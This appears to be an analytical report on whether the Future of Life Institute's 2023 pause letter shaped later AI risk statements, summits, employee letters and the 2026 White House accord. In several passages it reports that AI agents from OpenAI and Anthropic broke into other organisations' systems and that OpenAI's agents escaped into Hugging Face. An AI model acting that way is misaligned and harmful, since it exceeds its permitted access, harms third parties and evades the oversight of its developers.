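Trump moved towards one of these demands on 29 September 2026, when he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026).

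FLI had asked for audits in 2023, but so had Altman, Bengio and Blumenthal. The accord also came at the end of a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Those break-ins are a much more likely cause of the accord than a letter more than three years old.

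## The extinction statement of May 2023 and later calls to slow down

On 30 May 2023, nine weeks after the pause letter became widely known, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on AI's risks to society, published the extinction statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

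Any effect the pause letter had in making fear of AI respectable should be easiest to see in the extinction statement, though the statement also had its own history.

### Who proposed a single sentence

The idea for the extinction statement came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, credited him in a tweet on the day of publication, according to WRAL TechWire. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that he had "initiated" the statement. Neither account dates the proposal. If Krueger made it before 28 March, the pause letter can't have inspired it, though the letter could still have affected what the Center did with the proposal.

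Krueger was worried long before the letter. He told the parliamentarians that when he entered the field, after discovering deep learning in 2012, nobody was really thinking about human extinction. He said the topic was "taboo" for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it, but he raised it at every opportunity.

Hendrycks gave two main reasons for the statement. The first was to show how many people were worried. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that he called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their fears only in private. Hendrycks said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The second reason was to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, so the statement was kept very short. "We didn't want to push for a very large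 menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Roose. He also told Fortune that readers of a longer text "might object to small details", according to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*.

The pause letter called for a halt and seven other measures, which made it exactly the kind of text Hendrycks wanted to avoid. He may well have been thinking of it, but he did not name it in the remarks that Roose and Meyer quoted. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does not mention it either. It compares the signatories' concern with early discussions about atomic energy.

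The Center confirmed every signature by email or personal contact. It may have learned from the false names on FLI's list, but a few hundred prominent signatories are also much easier to check than tens of thousands of strangers.

### The two texts side by side

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Widely known from | 28 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | Just under 600 words | 22 words |
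| Demand | A halt of at least six months to training above the level of GPT-4, plus seven measures on governance | That reducing the risk should be a global priority |
| Risks named | Propaganda, loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction |
| Laboratory heads who signed | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic; Emad Mostaque of the smaller Stability AI signed | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |

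The extinction statement calls for much less than the pause letter but is blunter about the danger. FLI asked whether to build minds that might eventually "replace us", but the body of its letter does not contain the word "extinction".

The statement was also much vaguer. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction, how to prevent it or who should be responsible for preventing it. Hendrycks told Fortune he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policy.

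### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, was one of the statement's most famous signatories. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google at 75 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

His explanations for his change of mind all concern the technology. *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI* (Allyn, 2023) reports that a Google chatbot had seemed to understand one of his jokes, and that he had realised AI able to outperform people might be five years away instead of 30 to 50. He told an MIT Technology Review event on 4 May that the performance of systems like GPT-4 had helped convince him that computers might learn better than brains.

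Hinton had also begun to speak about AI risk before the letter could have encouraged him. In a CBS interview dated 25 March, three days before the letter was widely covered, he was asked whether AI might wipe out humanity and said it was "not inconceivable". *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, an online compilation from that May, includes the transcript. He said in the interview that the dangers worried him "a bit", which was milder than what he said after leaving Google. His job is the most likely explanation, since he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he worked there.

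Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He told CNN (2023) that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", and that it would be very hard to verify whether anyone had stopped. Daniel (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic". His reluctance to criticise his employer may also have kept him from signing, which would have meant asking Google to halt its own work.

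But he partly shared FLI's aim. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that companies should not scale the technology further until they understood whether they could control it. On 4 May he said it might be "quite sensible" to stop developing these systems altogether, but "completely naive" to think this would happen. The next day he wrote on Twitter that development should continue and that safety should get comparable resources. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless the earlier ones describe what he would have preferred and the tweet describes what he thought possible.

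Hinton's departure is therefore an alternative explanation for the extinction statement, and apparently was not influenced by the pause letter. It is also more directly connected to the statement than the letter is. Roose reported that the statement first went to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and then reached the big laboratories, where employees began to sign. An engineer at Google or OpenAI who worried about looking foolish could see that Hinton had already signed.

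### Whether the letter made signing safe

Max Tegmark claimed that the pause letter had made it safe to voice fears about AI. According to AIPressRoom, he had noticed in earlier conversations with AI researchers and technology chief executives that people kept these fears quiet. Hendrycks and Krueger both described the same silence, so Tegmark was probably right about it, but they did not say that the letter had ended it.

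If the pause letter made experts more willing to speak publicly about the risk of extinction from AI, that change was still incomplete by late May. On 20 April, three weeks after the letter's publication, Krueger (2023) still asked in the New Scientist article *Facing AI extinction* why more experts weren't speaking up. In late May, Hendrycks still thought that industry leaders needed to voice their concerns publicly.

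His article began with a White House press conference at which a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, could not help laughing. The reporter was quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superhuman AI for two decades and had just argued in Time magazine that the pause letter asked for too little. The letter had thus indirectly led to a question about human extinction at the White House within days of its publication.

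When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the extinction statement two months later, she answered seriously that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be mitigated. Her answer is a small sign that the Overton window had moved. The pause letter may have helped to move it, but so may two events that came in between, Hinton's resignation and the laboratory heads' meeting with the president. Her tone may also have changed because a warning from the people who build the technology is harder to laugh at than one writer's prediction.

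Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who criticised the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day it was published, thought extinction risk had already gone "mainstream" that year. They noted that Downing Street had invoked it and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. They had no reason to flatter the organisers of either the statement or the pause letter. Their observation fits Tegmark's account, but it would fit equally well if Hinton or GPT-4 had caused the change.

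The laboratory heads are poor examples of people whom the pause letter could have freed to speak about AI's risks. Altman had warned of catastrophe before the letter appeared. Hassabis had objected to it fiercely, and he did not say that it had made signing the extinction statement easier. He later explained that he had signed because credible people needed to contradict the idea that there was no risk at all, which he associated with LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. He would have liked the statement to include a sentence about AI's benefits.

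The pause letter is more likely to have mattered to people with less secure positions, such as junior researchers. Some of them may have signed in May because thousands of others had signed in March without ruining their careers.

### Whether the statement corrected the letter's faults

Four well-known people refused to sign the pause letter and then signed the extinction statement. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Hassabis thought a six-month moratorium would achieve nothing unless the whole world, including China, joined and somebody monitored it. He also feared that a long halt could backfire. Computer chips would keep improving, so far more people would be able to build dangerous systems when the halt ended, and they would be harder to coordinate than a few large laboratories.

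Hinton shared the worry about China. Yudkowsky had the opposite objection, that governments should ban such systems outright. He too signed the May statement, as Worley noted at the time in *Statement on AI Risk* (2023).

FLI could not have satisfied all four by rewording its demand, since a stricter pause would have pleased Yudkowsky but put Altman off further. The Center solved the problem by demanding no particular policy. This explains the new signatories better than a shift in opinion does, because all four had already spoken publicly about extreme risks when they refused to sign the letter.

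The statement's broad support had drawbacks. Meyer thought its lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for the company leaders, who could advertise the power of their technology without limiting what they might do later. He also thought the single sentence repeated one of the most criticised features of the pause letter, its focus on long-term risks instead of present harms. Meyer noticed that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, two of the pause letter's most famous signatories, had not signed the statement, but he did not say whether the Center had asked them.

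Hendrycks may plausibly have kept the extinction statement short because he had watched people argue over the longer pause letter. If so, the letter influenced the statement by serving as a warning. The timing and his stated reasons fit this explanation, but petition organisers have long known that vague demands attract more signatures, so he could have chosen a short text anyway. An early draft, or a message in which he or Krueger discussed FLI's difficulties, would be much better evidence.

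### Whether it would have come anyway

The third explanation is that GPT-4 prompted both the letter and the extinction statement, and that the statement would have appeared without the letter. This is convincing if it covers all the progress in AI from 2022 onwards, but GPT-4 alone is too narrow a cause. Hinton told the New York Times that his view had changed the year before, when Google and OpenAI began training systems on much larger amounts of data, and Krueger had been worried for a decade.

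By late May the laboratories were also making their own proposals. The week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI published a blog post suggesting an international body for AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to control the use of nuclear weapons. The post compared AI to nuclear technology, as the statement did, so it is not surprising that Altman signed.

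Without the pause letter, there would still have been a researcher with the idea for the extinction statement, an organisation willing to host it, several worried company leaders, and Hinton, newly free to speak. They would probably have produced some public warning in 2023. It might have come later and attracted less attention, and the organisers would not have had a recent example of how a specific demand could divide people who agreed about the danger. The letter probably affected the statement's form more than whether it appeared at all, though even the evidence for that is circumstantial.

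### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

FLI published a short statement of its own in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

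Of all the later calls, this text has the clearest connection to the pause letter. The same organisation wrote it, and Bengio, Wozniak and Stuart Russell signed both. Journalists noticed the connection at once, and The Decoder ran the headline *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

FLI also seems to have learned from the extinction statement. It kept the demand to a single sentence, which it called "succinct", and said it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Hendrycks had given much the same reason in 2023. The signatories were more politically varied than before and included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden.

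In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz placed the new statement between the two from 2023, because it asked for more than making AI risk a priority but did not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. He signed it, and had signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. In 2023 he had been glad that the pause letter existed, but he now called that a mistake, because he thought the letter had weakened the extinction statement and given opponents a "club" to use against anyone worried about AI.

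An old argument returned almost unchanged when Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected that FLI had not explained how a prohibition would work, and that enforcing one would take a global organisation with dangerous powers. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". That analogy is a weaker defence of the 2023 letter, which left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined. Campaigners against child labour could leave the definitions to parliaments, but FLI in 2023 wanted companies to act immediately, and they could not obey a limit that nobody had specified.

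The prohibition would also have restricted companies much less at first than the pause letter, which would have applied to the next generation of models. Mowshowitz observed that the prohibition's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own reckoning it would hardly affect development in that time.

Hinton also signed, although he had refused to support a pause because China would not stop. This was less of a reversal than it seems, because he considered a six-month halt by willing companies impossible to enforce but had never ruled out a treaty. In May 2023 he had told CNN that the United States and China might be able to agree on preventing an AI takeover, since both would lose, as in a nuclear war.

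### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next major call came on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

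Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Few of the 2023 pause letter's signatories had come from the leading laboratories.

The number of signatories had reached 1,224 by the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, as seeing "such strong consensus" across rival firms. The signatures don't show a consensus across the whole workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) reproduced a comparison of an early count with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, or roughly 4% of the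 three together. Many of the others may never have seen the letter, and Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

The employees did not mention the pause letter in their text. Mowshowitz praised them for distinguishing "pacing" from earlier terms "like pause, slowdown or shutdown", and for asking only for preparations. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause". Both men separated the new letter from ideas that people associate with 2023. Some of the drafters may have avoided the word "pause" because of the trouble it had caused, though neither commentator says so. That would be an unwelcome kind of influence for FLI.

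The distinction was missing from the headlines. Fortune called the proposal an "AI slowdown plan", and Stan's article opened with employees who wanted "a way to slow it down".

The new letter also addressed how to verify a slowdown, a problem that FLI had left open and that Hinton and Hassabis had both cited as a reason not to sign in 2023. In 2026 the employees asked governments to start by developing ways to verify one. This is not evidence that they were working from the old letter, because anyone who thinks seriously about slowing an industry down will run into the same problem.

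The events of 2026 explain the employees' letter much better than the pause letter does. In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, possibly faster with each generation. The company reported that its Claude models were already writing most of the code merged into its codebase. When Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter, it cited this research, not the 2023 campaign. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted responsibility days before the employees' letter came out.

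The Trump administration had meanwhile been restricting new models with few published rules. Nolan reported that export controls had made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of one of its models. Some employees may therefore have preferred an agreed procedure to improvised orders, though Nolan quotes no one who gave this reason.

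A few people took part in the debates of both 2023 and 2026. Krueger, who had since founded a non-profit called Evitable, told Nolan that many signatories probably acted out of a "general sense of uneasiness" with several sources. He added that it was "insane" to hand AI development over to systems whose goals might differ from what their makers intended. Ball, who had opposed FLI's statement nine months earlier and was now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed. He said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. In 2025 he had objected that FLI offered no workable way to enforce a prohibition, so he could support a request to develop a means of enforcement without changing his mind.

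### Amodei's essay and the response

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026 in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was not enough and the growth of AI's abilities had to be paced so that prevention could keep up. His main example was the escape of OpenAI's agents. The escape had done little damage, but he believed that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe.

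Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). These proposals overlap with FLI's, which also included outside audits and an industry-wide effort. But Amodei had refused to sign the pause letter, and by his own account he reached this position in 2026 because of events that year.

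Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". He said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". He had started xAI within months of signing the pause letter, so his endorsement is weak evidence of what he would do.

Others rejected the idea. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter in July.

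Later that month OpenAI paused more of its training after another incident, and Trump and six company heads signed the voluntary accord on audits. Neither step set a common pace for the industry. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). This came closest to the international effort that the employees had requested. The two governments' next exchange is due by November.

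## The British AI safety summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Seven months earlier the British government had shown little interest in such dangers. The pause letter came out just before this change, but ministers gave other reasons when they announced the summit.

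### From the white paper to the announcement

On 29 March, the first full day of coverage of the letter, UK ministers presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. They did not intend to legislate at first, because "rigid and onerous" requirements might hold back innovation. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, including fairness and accountability. The paper mentioned extreme dangers briefly. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, welcomed its promise to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as those from artificial general intelligence.

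The government had also announced a taskforce on foundation models on 13 March, in a review of its foreign and security policy. The taskforce was originally meant to give Britain its own capability in the technology. By June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the taskforce's job as leading "vital AI safety research". The pause letter came too late to have prompted the taskforce's creation, but it could have contributed to the change of purpose. Hogarth, an investor who had warned of a race to "God-like AI" in the Financial Times in April, could also have contributed.

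Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", but mentions neither the pause letter nor a summit. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat.

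TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the May meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to a summit in November. The declaration must be the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published that on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it before publication, or the two sources may have combined conversations from different weeks. If the sources are right about the invitation, the government was already planning the summit when the extinction statement came out.

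Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, and the documentary record links the announcement to the extinction statement but not to the pause letter. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) said that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It also cited the Downing Street meeting and recent talks among the G7 countries, but not the letter. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) also connected the announcement with the extinction statement, and described policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic".

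Sunak had commercial and diplomatic motives too. In the same press release he welcomed a new headquarters for the American software company Palantir, and officials boasted that leaving the EU let Britain act faster on AI. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, from the Institute for Government, judged that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership. These motives better explain why Sunak wanted to host an AI summit than why he chose safety as its subject.

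Advisers may have suggested the summit's subject. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring, according to TIME, and later became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. He was concerned that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but not with OpenAI or Anthropic. That concern alone could have led an adviser to propose a meeting of governments and laboratories, without any influence from the open letter.

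The letter has one documented connection to the idea of a summit. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament called for one in their reply to FLI. But they addressed von der Leyen and Biden, and there is no evidence that anyone in Downing Street took up their proposal. The letter probably added to the alarm that made Sunak receptive to a summit, as did GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the laboratory heads. The case that it played a larger part in the summit's origin depends almost entirely on timing.

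### The choice of frontier AI

In June the UK government planned to consider the risks of AI "including frontier systems". By August the scope had narrowed, and the government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* promised action on safety "at the frontier of AI technology". In September Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told a Washington conference that the summit was "aimed specifically at frontier AI", Axios reported.

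The countries at Bletchley defined the frontier mainly as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, which is close to the line FLI had drawn at GPT-4. But AI companies were using the same idea. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Clifford and Jonathan Black, Sunak's other representative, also held talks with "leading frontier AI organisations" before the summit, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The companies are a more likely source for the summit's scope than FLI, and that scope suited them for much the same reason as the threshold in their July promises to the White House.

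*WIRED*'s *Britain's Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess* (2023) reported that the summit's focus on long-term risks annoyed many British researchers, who would have preferred it to deal with nearer problems. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* agreed that the summit had emphasized long-term risks, but considered it a substantive contribution to AI governance.

Ministers came to share some of FLI's fears but did not accept its call for a pause. On 22 September, exactly six months after the date on the pause letter, Dowden told the United Nations, "I do not believe we can hold back the tide." A month later, Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). In a speech on 26 October, he spoke of humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence,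 which could end in extinction (Heale, 2023, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*). He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

### FLI's proposals

In September, the Future of Life Institute sent Sunak its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the covering letter, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre credited the pause letter with sparking the Senate hearings, the European Parliament's reply and a call from UNESCO. They did not include the summit in this list, and thanked Sunak for his "personal leadership" in convening it. The omission is only weak evidence that they saw no connection, because telling a prime minister that his summit was their doing would have been tactless.

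They mentioned the pause only as something they had called for in March. Their draft declaration instead asked countries to require independent audits of dangerous systems before release, monitor large concentrations of computing power, and restrict the open release of very capable models. A working group would plan a global agency for advanced AI. The draft said that reducing the risks "must become a global priority", wording very close to that of the extinction statement.

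The most demanding proposal was in FLI's plan for the period after the summit, which called for governments to license large training runs. A company would have to show that it was taking the required precautions before it started a run. Licensing could delay a run indefinitely, but only if the company failed to meet the standard.

Aguirre told Axios he hoped the British process would lead to "slowing down" AI. The reporters noticed that he had reframed his goal. His method had also changed, from a halt with a fixed minimum length to rules that might slow some companies, though his purpose was much the same. Nothing in the government's plans suggested that it would license AI training, so his hope depended on later meetings.

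FLI also advised on how to run the summit. It wanted autonomous weapons kept off the agenda because other talks already dealt with them, and it wanted companies to hand over their safety plans beforehand. Several leading companies published their safety policies in the week before the summit, at the government's request. Aguirre considered China "absolutely critical", and FLI told its newsletter readers that Britain had invited China "as encouraged by FLI". FLI claimed only to have encouraged the invitation, and a government organising a global summit on AI would have had to consider inviting China anyway.

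The Future of Life Institute (2024) wrote that the British government had selected it as a "key civil society participant" at Bletchley. The pause letter may well have helped the institute secure this place, as with Tegmark's invitation to the Senate forum, but most of the institute's proposals did not succeed.

### What the summit produced

About 100 people attended the summit. *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023) listed agreement among the EU and 28 countries as the first result, but warned that it was still early. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Sunak got the wording he wanted, but the declaration is not binding and sets no limit on training.

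A smaller group of governments, without China, also reached an agreement with leading companies on safety testing. According to the UK government (2023), the governments planned to develop shared methods, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to contribute to this work. In *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) called the progress limited but meaningful, and noted that Sunak had given few details about the early access to models that companies were promising.

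The table sets FLI's main proposals for the summit beside the results.

| FLI's proposal | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| Another summit every six months | South Korea would co-host a smaller one within six months, and France the next full one |
| Compulsory independent audits before release | Voluntary testing by governments |
| A working group to plan a global agency | A scientific report on the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio |
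| More public money for safety research | A British institute with £100 million, most of it promised earlier |
| Monitoring of computing power, limits on open release, and new liability rules | No agreement |
| Licences for large training runs | No agreement |

The summit's five official objectives did not include a pause. The UK government wanted a shared understanding of the risks and a process for working together, and its other three objectives concerned companies' safety measures, joint research and the benefits of AI. Delegates could have raised a pause in discussion, but that would have gone beyond what the hosts had asked them to settle.

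The AI Safety Institute is the summit's most substantial result. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three of the most advanced before their release, and had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME. Its staff checked whether models could help people carry out biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and looked for signs that a model could escape control. This partly meets FLI's request for testing of dangerous capabilities.

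But the institute had no power to stop a release. During negotiations over access, the government asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request after finding that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They often kept secret both the results and whether a company had acted on them. The institute depended on the goodwill of the companies it audited, whereas the auditor FLI described could have prevented a model's release by failing it.

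### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next meeting, held in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to safety as official themes. It also produced the commitment closest to a pause in the series. Sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level.

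A promise to stop training under certain conditions differs from FLI's demand in that each company would set its own threshold, nobody could enforce the promise, and training would continue unless a company found a danger it could not control. Anthropic had adopted a policy of this type in September 2023, and Altman had described a similar one in his Senate testimony that May. Some people in the industry who had rejected the pause letter therefore supported stopping under certain conditions.

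Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to form a network of safety institutes. That was probably the high point of the approach begun at Bletchley. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment, jobs and public uses of AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

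Within days the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus* (Meyer, 2025) reported the change alongside a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services. The government was moving the institute away from questions such as bias, but it kept working on weapons and cyber attacks, so "drops" is too strong for extreme risks. Still, ministers' interest in AI had clearly shifted towards growth. According to the New Statesman, Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on existential threats, was the guest at a cabinet meeting in November 2024 where Keir Starmer's ministers agreed their own commitment to AI.

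India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers built the programme around people, planet and progress, and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes. Extreme risk had been the main subject of the first summit, but was part of one theme at the fourth. It remained more prominent in the institutes and in Bengio's scientific reports than on the summits' agendas.

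### From a sequence to a cause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, interpret these events more optimistically. They argue that two rival states could each have a selfish reason to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, and that governments may be moving towards that situation. Aguirre and another member of FLI's staff co-wrote the paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

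In their model each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, with ruinous results for both sides. The most important quantity is C, the harm a state expects from such a disaster, measured against a safe victory worth 1. If its rival is pausing, a state will also prefer to pause when

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

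W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, is 0.85. L is the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. B measures how much speed a state gains by racing and equals (1 − s) divided by a number representing technological uncertainty.

Take two equally strong states in a winner-takes-all contest, so that W is 1 and L is 0.5. With uncertainty at 0.1, one of the values the paper uses, B is 1.5 and the threshold is

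6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6.

Each state will therefore keep to a joint pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The threshold for pausing while the rival races is about 8.9, according to the paper's corresponding formula. If a state's ratio is between these two figures, it wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing the pause letter, the extinction statement, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes. They write that the experts' warnings "triggered rapid political action". The order of events is consistent with this claim, and by November 2023 many governments were willing to publicly endorse fears that had recently seemed eccentric. But the events would have come in the same order if GPT-4 had alarmed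 experts first and ministers a little later, so the order doesn't show how much the letter contributed.

The argument about states requires only that governments became more worried, whether or not the letter was the cause. Whether the same history shows that the letter succeeded is a separate question.

The paper's account of government action ends with the Seoul summit, although the paper describes a build-up of institutions "by 2025". A longer account would have had to include Trump's revocation of the executive order, the Paris summit and the renaming of the British and American institutes. These events make the trend much less steady, though they don't prove that governments stopped worrying.

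New institutions are also a poor measure of C. A government can pay for safety tests because it expects modest risks, or because it wants the public to trust a technology it is eager to promote. When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, his government had set aside £100 million for the taskforce and £900 million for computing capacity. In the model, a state that builds AI systems as fast as it can is still racing, even if it also tests them.

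## What studies of news and social media show

If the pause letter widened the Overton window, people should have written about AI differently afterwards. Several groups of researchers have counted words, sorted tweets by mood or read newspaper articles from 2023. Only one group tried to measure the letter's effect, and it found a rise in talk of danger that lasted one day. Others found larger changes, but they mostly compared periods too long to separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

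### Twitter around 28 March

For *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Nicole Jess and Hasan Gokberk Bayhan collected tweets from 15 March to 12 April 2023, about two weeks either side of the first wide coverage. They built a network of 1,323 accounts by linking those that had replied to, retweeted or mentioned one another.

Jess and Bayhan measured sentiment with two programs, TextBlob and VADER, which score a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The daily average stayed slightly positive, between 0.02 and 0.18 on VADER and between 0.05 and 0.15 on TextBlob. They concluded that the letter had very little influence on sentiment. They also marked every tweet containing "risk", "danger" or "harm". Use of these words jumped on 28 March and returned to its earlier level the next day.

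A one-day jump is poor evidence of a wider Overton window, because people who felt newly free to talk about danger would have kept doing so in April. The jump also doesn't fit the letter's timing very well. Much of the coverage came on 29 March, so talk prompted by the letter should have been at least as heavy that day as on the 28th. Early leaks don't explain why the talk would stop just as newspapers took up the story. Jess and Bayhan do not report what the tweets of 28 March were about, so something else may have caused part of the jump.

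Jess and Bayhan also describe the jump in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They attribute much of it to retweets of a few influential accounts when discussing the daily counts, but when discussing their network diagrams, they write that the words were dispersed across the network, which hinted at "a broader linguistic evolution". People who retweet a post containing the word "risk" have shown interest in it but have not chosen the word themselves, so a thousand retweets are much weaker evidence of a change in what people are willing to say than a thousand original tweets about risk would be.

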